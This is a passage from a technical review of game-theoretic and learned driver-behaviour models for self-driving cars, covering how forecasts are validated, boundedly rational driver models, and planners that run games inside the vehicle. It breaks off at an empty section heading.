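An error of more than seven metres is longer than a car, and at the recorded vehicles' average speed of 3.2 m/s it corresponds to roughly two seconds of travel. About 90% of the squared error lies along the path, so the predictions usually get a car's path right but its timing wrong.

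Part of the cause is that the recordings lack the timing of the traffic lights. A car that starts moving two seconds after its light changes looks much like one that starts as soon as its light changes, two seconds later.

Modelling every driver as average also causes errors. When Khakpour and colleagues gave every vehicle its group's average parameters, the simulated cars travelled at 3.72 m/s, about half a metre per second too fast. Over 8.4 seconds, that puts a car more than four metres too far ahead. The path depends nonlinearly on the parameters, so a driver with average parameters does not drive at the average speed.

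Khakpour and colleagues also gave each vehicle the complete set of parameters of one real driver from the calibration data, chosen at random from the same group. The simulated average speed was then 3.00 m/s, and speeds varied between vehicles 92% as much as in the recordings, compared with 81% for the average driver. The position error was 7.04 metres instead of 7.43, but the difference was not significant. Random draws are clearly better for filling a simulator with realistic traffic. The researchers still recommend the average driver for predicting one particular car, which gave more accurate speeds and accelerations.

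### How a small error can hide a wrong passing order

An average position error does not show which car went first. Suppose cars A and B approach a crossing point at 5 m/s, and A reaches it after 4 seconds and B after 5. The table compares three forecasts by the error in each car's position near the crossing.

| | A arrives | B arrives | Position error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | 4 s | 5 s | – | A goes first |
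| **Both late** | 6 s | 7 s | 10 m | A goes first |
| **Order swapped** | 5 s | 4 s | 5 m | B goes first |
| **In between** | 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 2.5 m | The cars collide |

Of the three forecasts, the only one with the right order has the largest error, and the one with the smallest error predicts a crash. A self-driving car in A's position could safely use only the forecast with the right order.

A model can lower its squared error by predicting a crash. Suppose it gives each car an equal chance of going first. If it predicts one order, its error is 0 half the time and 5 metres otherwise, so its average squared error is 12.5 square metres. If it places each car midway between its two possible positions, its error is always 2.5 metres and its squared error is 6.25 square metres, though neither driver would do what it predicts.

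A model can be tested directly by counting how often it correctly predicts which car goes first. When given the end points, the game of Khakpour and colleagues got the order right in seven of the eight test pairs in which one driver waited for a gap. This is weak evidence that the game can forecast who will yield, because eight pairs are very few and the end points can themselves show which car went first.

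Even a high success rate at predicting which car goes first can be unimpressive, because the order is often obvious in advance. In *Comparing merging behaviors observed in naturalistic data*, Srinivasan, Hasan and colleagues (2021) studied merges in NGSIM recordings of two highways, US 101 and I-80. For each merge, they calculated when each car would reach the merge point if it kept its current speed. A car that was ahead by more than about one second on US 101, or two seconds on the slower I-80, almost always went first. The order was uncertain only when the two cars would have arrived at nearly the same time.

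The simple rule "whoever is ahead goes first" would get most merges right without using rewards or an equilibrium. A game has to beat that rule when neither car is clearly ahead, because that is when drivers have to work out who goes first. The 86% accuracy that Kang and Rakha reported for their merging game is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the simple rule would have been on the same merges.

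Srinivasan and colleagues also checked whether a neural network trained on these recordings reproduced two habits of human drivers. It matched the tendency of the car in front to go first, including the uncertainty about which car would go first when they were level. Drivers on US 101 also changed lanes more often when a merging car was about to arrive at the same time as them, apparently to make room. The network did not reproduce this, and its average position error did not reveal the failure.

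### A driver model that predicted the right manoeuvre 40% of the time

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, argue for checking a model's tactical behaviour first and its operational behaviour second. Tactical behaviour is the choice of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or staying behind another car, and operational behaviour is how the driver carries it out, for example how large a gap they leave. Siebinga and colleagues criticise Schwarting and colleagues for reporting only averaged errors, which they consider too crude a measure of how people interact.

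One study tested its method on the human driver model from the planner of Sadigh and colleagues. The model represents a single driver who maximises a reward for speed, lane position, staying on the road and avoiding other cars, so it is not a Nash game. The results still matter for games because the driver's reward serves the same purpose in both.

Siebinga and colleagues took 5,581 lane changes to the left from the highD recordings of German highways and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a separate reward to each one. The fitting failed in 2,302 cases. They then placed each of the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers in the same situation its reward had been fitted to, and gave it the future movements of all the cars around it.

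| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind another car | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

None of the human drivers had crashed or left the road. Even when the model did change lanes, it changed later and closer to the car ahead than the human drivers did. At the moment of the lane change, the inverse time to collision averaged 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for the human drivers. These figures correspond to about two and five seconds before a crash if neither car changed speed.

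The researchers traced many of the collisions to the reward's safety term, which penalises being within a fixed-size area around another car. People often enter that area when they move into a gap in the next lane. The fitting procedure can match this behaviour only by giving safety a low weight, as if the person hardly minded being near other cars. In the simulation, a driver with that low weight has no reason to enter the penalised area by changing lanes, so it stays in its lane and hits the slower car ahead. More data of the same kind would not help, because the problem comes from the shape of the safety term.

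Some of the failures come from the set-up. The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, in which a car at the average speed of about 30 m/s travels six metres. A driver with such a short horizon cannot see that changing lanes now will avoid a slow truck later. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of planning steps from the earlier work and the length of each step from the recordings, and did not test longer horizons. The intersection game uses a much longer planning horizon and penalises predicted close approaches, so the 40% figure should not be applied to it.

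The test also included only situations where a person changed lanes. A model that always moved left would have scored 100%, provided it never crashed or left the road. A full validation would include cases where people stayed in their lane. The researchers did not connect the model to a self-driving car, so they could not tell how many of these errors would be dangerous, and a cautious car might cope with some of them.

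The study shows that fitting a reward to real driving is not enough to make the model drive like a person, even in the same situation. The average distance from the recorded path could easily have hidden this, because a car that drifts slightly too far sideways and hits its neighbour may still be less than a metre from that path.

### Learned traffic models and what the game offers instead

Most current traffic models are neural networks that learn to imitate large collections of recorded driving, without giving drivers explicit rewards. Khakpour and colleagues compared their game's errors with published results for such networks. When given only the route, the game's predicted positions were off by an average of 3.02 metres over the first six seconds. Networks that make a single forecast had errors of 3.69 to 4.61 metres on nuScenes, a different set of driving recordings.

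The similarity is encouraging for a model with so few parameters, but the comparison is unfair to both methods. The networks used the cars' earlier motion, while the game used data from only one instant. However, the game was given each car's route, which the networks had to predict. The traffic also differed, and the cars in Washington averaged 3.2 m/s, so they had little chance to stray far from the forecast.

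Researchers now often compare learned models on a public benchmark, Waymo's *Sim Agents*. A model receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds, in which every car, cyclist and pedestrian moves. The benchmark measures how probable the recorded behaviour is among those 32 versions, using features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest road user, collisions and red-light violations. The weighted average across these features is the realism score. Even a perfect simulator would not score 1, because it would spread its predictions over the different things people might do.

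*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a leading imitation model. On average, the closest of SMART-R1's simulated futures was 1.30 metres from the recorded one. This distance cannot be compared with the game's 7.42 metres, because choosing the best of many attempts with hindsight is much easier than getting a single one right.

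The benchmark's features also don't record which car went first, which matters in a merge. In the crossing example, swapping the order of A and B leaves their speeds unchanged and, if the two approaches are alike, hardly changes the distance between the cars. A simulator that consistently made the wrong driver yield could therefore lose few points.

High realism doesn't guarantee safe driving either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares an imitation model with programs trained by self-play, in which they drive among copies of themselves for a reward. As in a driving game, each driver adapts to the others. Without human data, the self-play programs scored 0.68 for realism, and their speeds and accelerations were especially unlike those of people. Some human data raised the score to 0.725. The imitation model, trained on 52 days of human driving,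 scored 0.755 but collided more often and completed fewer of its trips. The low score without human data suggests that sensible rewards chosen by a game's designers are not enough to produce human-like motion.

Developers have also begun to train models directly on the benchmark's score, as *RLFTSim* (2026) describes. This can make the simulated traffic more realistic, but it makes the score less useful as an independent check on habits the benchmark doesn't measure.

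A harder problem for both games and learned models is showing that they correctly predict how people would respond if the self-driving car acted differently, for example by pushing in or holding back. Waymo requires the model that moves the other road users to be separate from the one that moves the car, so that engineers could reuse the road-user model with new versions of the car's software. But the score compares the simulation with a single recorded future, so it can't test responses to anything the car didn't do. Rahmani and colleagues call the ability to predict such responses "counterfactual validity under intervention" and point out that earlier surveys of traffic models had not addressed it.

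A calibrated game makes its assumptions visible. An engineer who wants to know how a junction would work with more cautious drivers can raise the conflict weight and solve the game again. An ordinary imitation model has no single number that corresponds to caution. The game also needs far less data than an imitation model. Its 370 calibration cases add up to about an hour of recorded scenes.

Learned models are closing part of that gap. Lu and colleagues built one with separate settings for safety, speed, acceleration and keeping to the road. In their tests, changing the speed or safety setting shifted the simulated driving steadily in the intended direction. This control made the driving somewhat less realistic, with a realism score of 0.7145, well below SMART-R1's. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the settings reveal what a driver wants.

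The same caution applies to the game, since the recordings leave its conflict weight largely undetermined. The game has the advantage that an engineer can see the weight, change it and trace the effect on each driver's plan. An imitation model is the natural first choice for forecasting ordinary traffic when recordings are plentiful, although Khakpour and colleagues did not run one on their recordings. The game is more useful when data are scarce or for predicting what would happen if drivers' priorities changed.

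## Drivers who do not choose the best response

A game can predict how drivers would react to changed priorities only if real drivers respond to one another roughly as the players in the game do. In a Nash equilibrium, every driver correctly predicts what the others will do and picks the plan with the highest reward. Modellers usually justify the correct predictions by assuming that drivers know one another's rewards and can work out one another's choices from them.

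These assumptions can fail separately. Two drivers can collide even if each chooses a best response to what they expect, because they are wrong about what the other will do. A driver can also predict the other car correctly and still brake too late. Knowing other drivers' rewards is less essential, because a driver can learn from years of merging what people usually do without learning what any of them wants.

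Sarkar (2022), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, tests thirty models of driver behaviour on recorded traffic and notes that people rarely choose the action with the highest reward in a model. But the modeller defines that reward and may have left out something the driver cares about.

### Choosing better actions more often

A quantal response equilibrium drops the assumption that drivers always optimise but keeps the assumption that their expectations are correct. Drivers choose better actions more often, and each correctly anticipates how often the others will err. In the usual logit form, the probability of an action is

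*P*(action) = exp(*λ* × expected reward of the action) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

The precision *λ* sets how closely choices follow rewards. When *λ* is 0, every action is equally likely, and as it grows, choices approach a Nash equilibrium. Mehr and colleagues applied the same idea to continuous motion when they estimated rewards from noisy equilibrium paths.

In the merge game, if the other driver goes with probability *p*, going is worth 3 − 13*p* more than waiting. If both drivers behave alike, *p* must satisfy

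*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(3 − 13*p*)))

| Precision *λ* | Each driver goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 9% |
| 10 | 24% | 6% |
| No errors (mixed Nash equilibrium) | 23% | 5% |

At a precision of 1, the expected reward is about −1.57 for going and about −0.70 for waiting, but each driver goes 30% of the time. Collisions are therefore more common than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

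Even when the model allows for errors, it does not determine who goes first. At the same precision *λ* there are two other equilibria, in which one driver goes 95% of the time and the other almost never. These disappear only when *λ* falls below about a third, so a modeller who assumes fairly careful drivers still has to choose among equilibria. The precision is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving *λ* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so values of *λ* from different models are not comparable.

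*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied quantal response to left turns across oncoming traffic. The turning driver chooses among three accelerations, from −1 to 1 m/s², and the oncoming driver among five, from −2 to 2 m/s². Each driver's reward combines safety, the time needed to reach the exit and a constant for priority, which is larger for the oncoming driver. The weights on these three parts can differ across the 15 combinations of accelerations. The precision varies with the driver's distance from the point where the paths cross.

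The calibration used 819 frames from CitySim recordings of two neighbouring intersections in Florida. On the test data, the model predicted the turning driver's acceleration correctly 78.8% of the time and the oncoming driver's 78.5%. The model's precision for the oncoming driver rose as that driver approached the crossing point, while its precision for the turning driver peaked 12 metres before that point.

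The accuracy is probably somewhat overstated, because Lian and colleagues kept the parameters that scored best on the test data. The sample of 819 frames is also small for a model with 90 reward weights. At the recordings' 30 frames per second, it would cover only 27 seconds of interaction.

They did not report how well a Nash equilibrium predicts the same recordings. They compared the models only in simulation, over 1,000 left turns with random starting positions and speeds. One version of the quantal model used the calibrated parameters, and another used the initial values from earlier literature.

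| | Quantal, calibrated | Quantal, initial values | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 19 | 15 | 23 |
| Average time until both cars finished | 9.11 s | 9.17 s | 10.20 s |
| Average fuel used by both cars | 37.2 mL | 37.2 mL | 43.0 mL |

The calibrated model finished about 11% sooner than the Nash model and used about 14% less fuel, but the uncalibrated version did almost as well. The differences in collisions could easily be due to chance. None of these measures indicates which model drives more like a person.

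Much of the smoothness comes from how the simulation turns probabilities into motion. Far from the crossing point, a quantal car mostly applies the average of its possible accelerations, weighted by their probabilities. In one example, the most likely action for an oncoming car 34 metres away was to brake at 2 m/s², with a probability of 29%. But speeding up was also fairly likely, so the average was to brake at only 0.3 m/s², while the Nash car braked hard. A real driver would either brake or speed up, so the average can be an acceleration that no driver would choose.

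Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, object that the precision parameter combines different causes. A low value may mean that drivers don't mind which action they take, that they are torn between safety and progress, or that the model is wrong. An engineer cannot tell which is true from the fitted value alone, and each calls for a different correction.

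### Thinking only a step or two ahead

Level-k models drop the assumption that expectations are correct. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule without considering what others might do. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. If level-0 drivers in the merge game always go, the recursion runs as follows:

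| Level | Expects the other driver to | Chooses to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Go |
| 1 | Go | Wait |
| 2 | Wait | Go |
| 3 | Go | Wait |

When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, both get through smoothly, and their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers collide. The model can therefore explain standoffs and crashes without assuming that drivers make random errors.

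In a cognitive hierarchy model, drivers expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. Suppose a level-2 driver believes that a share *f* of other drivers are at level 0 and the rest at level 1. The other driver then goes with probability *f*, so it is worthwhile for the level-2 driver to go only if *f* is below the game's 23% threshold. A level-2 driver who thinks that a quarter of drivers never give way will therefore wait.

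In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) found the same weakness in simulated highway merges. They took the road layout, typical speeds and typical gaps from NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80. They trained drivers at levels 1 to 3, and then a fourth type that picks one of these levels every half second based on the surrounding traffic. The table shows how often each type crashed during a run.

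| Driver | Others one level lower | Others of the same type | Mixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Switches levels | – | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Drivers with a fixed level of reasoning crash more when the others are not at the level they expect. Switching levels reduces crashes, but the switching driver was trained in mixed traffic, so its low crash rate there is unsurprising. Even a crash rate of 1.2% is far too high for real people. On the 305-metre simulated road, that is roughly 60,000 crashes per million miles, while the national average is about 2, according to *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2020).

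Albaba and Yildiz tested level-k drivers against recorded traffic. Their level-0 driver follows four rules, such as braking hard when the car in front is close and getting closer. The level-1 driver learned its best response by trial and error among 125 level-0 drivers on a simulated ring road. Repeating this process produced the level-2 and level-3 drivers.

For each driver in the NGSIM recordings, the 2020 paper counted how often the driver braked, sped up or changed lanes in each situation that the driver had met often enough. A situation counted as a success if a statistical test did not reject the model's probabilities at the 5% level. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019), by the same authors, used the same kind of test. The main success rates in the 2020 paper were 77% on US 101 and 72% on Interstate 80.

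Failing to reject a model is weak support for it when there are few observations. Suppose a driver met a situation three times and braked every time, while the model gave braking a probability of 40%. Under the model, this would happen with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the test would not reject the model, even though it gave a 60% probability to the driver not braking. Albaba and Yildiz reduced this problem by excluding rare situations. However, they compared their model with a driver who picks actions at random, so the results do not show whether limited reasoning predicts drivers' actions better than an equilibrium does.

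Sarkar and colleagues compared several kinds of reasoning on the same 1,678 encounters between a turning driver and an oncoming one, which they extracted from recordings of a busy Canadian intersection and German intersections in the inD dataset. In their games, drivers decide every two seconds whether to wait or proceed. Each driver has a personal safety level and considers progress only among actions safer than that level.

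Level-0 drivers are either accommodating, which means they wait by default and proceed only if waiting does not meet their safety level, or non-accommodating, which means they proceed by default. The level-1 driver watches the other car, works out which safety levels would explain the other driver's choices so far, and responds to those. The comparison also includes quantal level-k, which adds logit errors to limited reasoning, and two loosened equilibria. One allows any action that is safe enough for the driver, and the other allows most actions that belong to the same manoeuvre as the equilibrium action. The table gives the share of encounters that each model matched.

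| Model | Canada, left turns (1,103) | Canada, right turns (311) | Germany, left turns (187) | Germany, right turns (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating rule | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Non-accommodating rule | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Level 1 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Quantal level-k (precision 0.5) | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Equilibrium, safe enough | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, same manoeuvre | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |

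The accommodating rule did best in every column, although it ignores what the other driver wants. Sarkar and colleagues point out that most people who turn across traffic give way. The two level-0 rules together match every encounter, but together they allow any behavior, so no recording could disprove the combination.

The models in the other rows are hard to rank because they were scored by different standards. Quantal level-k matches an encounter only if it gives the observed behaviour a probability of at least 50%. The remaining models match if any safety level makes the behaviour acceptable, which favours models that accept many actions. The safe-enough equilibrium matched more encounters than level 1 in three of the four groups, but only if drivers are assumed to care very little about safety. Its average safety level was between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Sarkar and colleagues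 therefore consider level 1 the more reasonable model. An exact equilibrium always counts as safe enough under their definition, so it could not have matched more encounters than the safe-enough equilibrium did.

They also criticise the assumption in Nash, leader-follower and level-k models that drivers agree on what kind of reasoning everyone is using. Their suggested planner for a self-driving car keeps a list of all the driver types that fit the other car's behaviour so far, then chooses the action with the best result against the least favourable type on the list.

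### A plan, a belief and a limit on risk

Quantal response and level-k models both still assume that drivers try to maximise a reward. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) want to drop that assumption. In their earlier validation study, a reward-maximising driver model made the same lane change as the human driver in only 40% of cases. They object that people do not consistently maximise a reward, that game theory leaves out communication, and that most traffic games give drivers only a few actions to choose from.

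Letting drivers choose whole trajectories largely resolves the complaint about short lists. The complaint about communication applies to games in which drivers already know one another's rewards and so have nothing to find out. Game theory also has models in which a player's actions reveal private information, but the driving games described so far rarely use them.

*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) describes an experiment the same researchers ran to see what people do. Nine pairs of volunteers took part, with each person controlling one of two cars on roads that joined at a single point. They watched from above on separate screens and could communicate only through the cars' motion. They could brake and accelerate but not steer, and neither driver had priority. The researchers asked them to keep their initial speed of about 10 m/s but avoid a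 collision, and made them wait 20 seconds after a crash.

Both cars began in a tunnel, where the drivers could see but not control them. The 11 combinations of position and speed would all have led to a collision if nobody had reacted. Each pair drove each combination ten times, for 990 trials in total.

The starting positions and speeds mostly determined who went first. In five of the ten unequal combinations, the same car went first in every trial without a crash, whichever pair was driving. Each extra metre of projected lead at the merge point roughly tripled a car's odds of going first. At equal projected positions, being 0.8 m/s faster cut a car's odds to about a fifteenth, because the faster car usually left the tunnel behind the slower one. Differences in people's rewards can therefore decide the order only when the cars are closely matched.

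Drivers also tended to hold one acceleration for a while and then switch abruptly to another, so graphs of their speed show straight lines with sharp corners. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people do not continuously optimise. Drivers seem to settle on a plan that is good enough and keep it until it becomes unacceptable, which psychologists call satisficing.

Another finding fits equilibrium models better. In most trials without a crash, one driver's first move was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. The drivers had apparently formed matching expectations in the tunnel, as a Nash equilibrium requires. But each pair met 110 times, so they may have learned each other's habits, which strangers on a ramp cannot do.

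Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, turned these observations into a model. Each simulated driver repeats the following steps:

1. Plan one constant acceleration for the next six seconds, for comfort and to stay near the preferred speed.
2. Watch the other car's position, speed and recent acceleration, and form a belief about where it could be at each moment. Erratic driving makes the belief less certain.
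3. Calculate the probability that the planned path and the other car's believed position will overlap. This is the perceived risk.
4. Keep the plan unless the risk exceeds a personal threshold. If it does, find a new acceleration that lowers the risk enough.

The driver returns to normal driving once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds. Both thresholds also change with the cars' relative positions and speeds, because the driver behind usually has more reason to act.

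The thresholds explain why one driver often does most of the collision avoidance. In the third pair, the fitted upper thresholds were 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right. If both perceive a 55% risk of collision, only the left driver reacts. This lowers the risk for both, so the right driver may never need to react. The right driver does not have to expect the left driver to yield, and neither has to know what the other wants.

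Siebinga and colleagues used the model to simulate all 990 trials. The simulations had 29 crashes, compared with 28 in the experiment, and an average gap of 4.8 metres at the merge point, compared with 4.5. The model also reproduced the sharp corners in the speed graphs and the unequal effort within pairs. A car projected to be ahead was more likely to go first, as in the experiment, but speed had a weaker effect than it did for people.

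The model predicted less well how the gap varied between pairs and conditions. It also sometimes brought a car to a complete stop after a misunderstanding, which never happened with people. The tests are not fully independent of the data, because the researchers chose each driver's thresholds to match that driver's change of speed in the first second after the tunnel, and set ten other parameters by hand, some to resemble the recordings. But they did not directly fit the gaps or the order of merging, so agreement on those is better evidence for the model than a close fit to the paths would be.

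The model still uses optimisation when a driver makes a new plan. It minimises the squared acceleration and the squared departure from the preferred speed, quantities similar to those in the cost functions of driving games. The sharp corners arise because each plan can contain only one acceleration and the driver seldom revises the plan. A Nash game with the same two restrictions might produce similar graphs. The experiment is therefore good evidence against continuous re-optimisation but weaker evidence against equilibrium.

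### An equilibrium as a way of calculating

A defender of Nash models can accept all of this and still use an equilibrium to calculate how a conflict ends, however drivers actually decide. Khakpour and colleagues take this view of their intersection game. Experienced drivers may reach nearly the same outcome through habit, traffic rules and watching each other. On this view, the test of the model is how well it predicts, and the intersection game did slightly better than its independent version.

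Siebinga and colleagues accept that game theory suits rational agents, such as automated vehicles that communicate with each other, but advise caution in using it to predict how people behave. Their concern matters most outside the conditions used for calibration, where the two kinds of model can make different predictions.

If a merging car edges slightly closer, the through driver in a typical trajectory game gives way slightly, whereas the through driver in the risk model does nothing until the threshold is reached and then makes a noticeable correction. Researchers could test this in a simulator by having a computer-controlled car move over by different amounts. A gradual response would be evidence for continuous best responses, and a sudden one would be evidence for thresholds.

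Researchers could also vary what drivers have seen without changing the situation they face. Two cars might leave the tunnel in the same positions and at the same speeds whether one of them had driven steadily or erratically. A standard Nash game with known rewards starts from the current positions and speeds, so it predicts the same behaviour in both cases. In the risk model, erratic driving makes the other driver less certain and more likely to act. The keyboard experiment of Geary and colleagues is consistent with this, since people's beliefs about the automated car changed where they merged.

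In the mixed equilibrium of the merge game, raising one driver's crash penalty changes only how often the other driver goes. Each driver's probability of going must leave the other driver indifferent, so it depends only on the other driver's rewards. If the penalty rises from 10 to 100 for the merging driver only, and both drivers know this, the merging driver should still go 23% of the time, but the through driver's share should fall from 23% to 3%. One would expect the merging driver to become more cautious instead, and the risk model predicts this too if a greater fear of crashing means a lower threshold. Comparing these predictions with drivers' behaviour would be a fair test only if the modeller said beforehand which equilibrium to expect, because a change in the penalty might also lead drivers to settle on a different one.

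The most direct way to compare a Nash game with the risk model would be to fit both to the same drivers and then use each to predict the order and the gaps for new pairs. Siebinga and colleagues did not fit a game to their trials, but they have published the data, so other researchers could.

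## Running the game inside a self-driving car

A solver can take as long as necessary to reproduce recorded traffic, but inside a self-driving car it has to finish while the other drivers are still moving, and the software has observed each of them for only a few seconds. The car therefore uses a receding horizon, which means it plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan, and then plans again.

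### One planning cycle

The planner of Schwarting and colleagues repeats five steps:

1. Measure the position, heading and speed of every nearby car.
2. Update the estimate of each driver's social value orientation (SVO).
3. Choose the self-driving car's own SVO.
4. Solve the game to get the car's plan and a forecast for each driver.
5. Carry out the start of the car's plan and return to the first step.

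Designers must decide how much of each plan the car carries out before it replans. In the ambulance simulations of Buckman and colleagues, every vehicle plans five seconds ahead and follows the plan for two seconds before replanning. The ambulance averaged about 13 m/s in dense traffic, so it travelled about 27 metres between plans. If another driver changed their mind just after the ambulance had planned, the ambulance would not respond for almost two seconds. Replanning more often shortens that delay but leaves less time for each calculation.

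Each calculation starts from the previous plan, extended by a stretch of ordinary lane-following. This saves time, and because solvers tend to return an equilibrium close to their starting guess, it also helps the car keep the passing order it has already chosen.

### Estimating a stranger's SVO

To estimate a driver's SVO, the program tries out several candidate angles. For each one, it predicts the path that a driver with that angle would have taken over the last few moments, and measures the distance *d* between that path and the real one. The candidate's score is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that is highest when the paths coincide:

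score = exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²)

The width *s* sets how much error the program tolerates. In the example below, *s* is 1 metre and the candidates start equally likely. The program compares how far each candidate would have travelled in two seconds with how far the driver went, which was 19.7 metres while the cars were far apart and 16.5 metres during the merge.

| Candidate | Predicted, far apart | Probability | Predicted, during merge | Probability |
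|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic (0°) | 20.0 m | 33% | 20 m | Under 1% |
| Prosocial (45°) | 19.9 m | 33% | 18 m | 27% |
| Altruistic (90°) | 19.8 m | 34% | 16 m | 73% |

When the cars are far apart, all three candidates would drive almost identically, so the observation provides almost no information about the angle. This is why the estimate in Schwarting and colleagues' simulated merge was accurate only while the two cars were interacting strongly. They also describe a second score, based on how close the observed path is to optimal for a driver with the candidate angle.

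The same difficulty arises in their simulated left turn, where the self-driving car lets two egoistic drivers pass and turns in front of a third, altruistic one. An oncoming driver reveals little about their SVO angle until they start to brake, and by then any planner that tracks speed can detect the braking. The SVO estimate adds a forecast of whether the driver will keep making room. The other drivers were simulated and followed their assigned angles, so the simulation does not test that forecast on people.

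Buckman and colleagues assume that the ambulance already knows every driver's angle and does not have to estimate it. In simulations with 30 drivers, an ambulance with this knowledge travelled an average of 473 metres in 38 seconds when all the drivers were egoistic and 506 metres when they were all prosocial towards it. Egoistic drivers sometimes blocked both lanes because they had no reason to move over. Buckman and colleagues warn that if the estimated angles are wrong, the ambulance and the drivers are in effect playing different games, and the method no longer guarantees safety.

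*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that instead estimates each driver's style during the merge and adjusts its game's payoffs as the driver reacts. It too has little evidence of a driver's style before the interaction begins.

### Reweighting a learned predictor's forecasts

Neural networks forecast ordinary traffic well, so a planner could use their forecasts as the starting point for a game. *Driving is a Game*, published in December 2025, does this with a method called Bayesian iterated best response. The method chooses among candidate paths and does not optimise new ones. For each nearby road user, a network predicts five possible paths for the next four seconds, each with a probability. For the car itself, a rule-based program generates 128 paths at various speeds that stay in the lane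 or move to a neighbouring one.

The game then changes how much weight each path carries. In every round, the program goes through the road users in turn, starting with the self-driving car, and updates each path:

new weight = old weight × exp(*c* × reward)

A path loses reward if it collides with or comes too close to the paths the others are likely to take. The car's own paths also earn reward for progress and comfort. The confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the game may change the network's forecast for each driver.

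Suppose the car is certain to merge, and the network predicts an 80% chance that the driver behind will hold speed, causing a collision, and a 20% chance that the driver will ease off. The collision penalty is 1.5, as in the paper. The table gives the probability that the driver holds speed in a simplified version of the game with only these paths.

| Rounds | Full confidence (*c* = 1) | Half confidence (*c* = 0.5) |
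|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 47% | 65% |
| 2 | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 0.2% |

The forecast becomes more certain with each round because the program applies the same penalty again, not because it has new information about the driver. The paper reports that the probabilities concentrate on one outcome and presents this as a sign of convergence, but some of that concentration follows from the formula. The game also has no penalty for other road users who give way, since the program calculates progress only for the self-driving car. Only the network's original probabilities and the confidence term keep the game from predicting that everyone will yield.

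As the drive continues, the program compares each driver's motion with the network's original forecast and with the reweighted one. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the confidence term *c*, the probability that the reweighted forecast is better. If a driver keeps failing to make room, *c* falls and the car goes back to predicting first and planning second. In tests, this mainly improved the time to collision, most of all during lane changes.

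The tests ran in the nuPlan simulator, without real drivers. The other cars replayed recordings, followed the intelligent driver model, or followed a learned traffic model that imitates people more closely. The fairest baseline for the game-playing planner is one that chooses from the same kind of path list but assumes that the other cars keep a constant velocity. A third version uses the constant-velocity forecast to shorten the list to 28 paths before it plays the game. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.

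| Test set | Other cars | No game | Game | Shortened list, then game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard validation set | Formula | 92.7 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Random selection | Formula | 92.5 | 90.9 | 93.0 |
| Hard cases | Formula | 80.8 | 79.6 | 83.0 |
| Lane changes | Formula | 84.1 | 81.2 | 84.5 |
| Standard validation set | Learned | 88.5 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| Random selection | Learned | 89.5 | 86.5 | 90.2 |
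| Hard cases | Learned | 75.0 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Lane changes | Learned | 63.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

The game alone did better than the planner without it in only two of the eight comparisons. The version with the shortened list did better in all eight, but by at most 2.7 points. The 11% improvement that the paper highlights comes from the last row, which covers 30 lane-change scenarios in light to dense traffic.

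In those scenarios, the improvement came from keeping a safer distance. With the game, the car maintained a safe time to collision in 26 of the 30 scenarios, compared with 20 without it, while collisions differed by only one scenario. The car also made slightly less progress and gave a less comfortable ride with the game. PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner, scored only 54.1 on the same test, but it cannot change lanes. When the other cars replayed recordings, PDM-Closed scored slightly higher than either version of the game on the standard validation set.

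Two rounds were nearly as good as ten. On the random selection with formula-driven traffic, the score was 61.9 before the first round, 89.9 after one, 90.4 after two and 90.9 after ten. Before the first round, all of the car's paths have equal weight and the program picks a very cautious one, so the jump in the first round does not measure the benefit of the game. The planner without a game scored 92.5 on this test.

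Fewer rounds would not make the method fast enough either. The calculation took 172 milliseconds with no rounds, and each round added about 9 milliseconds. A car that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for all the computation in each cycle. The researchers expect a more efficient implementation to meet that limit.

### Two vehicle tests with a real driver

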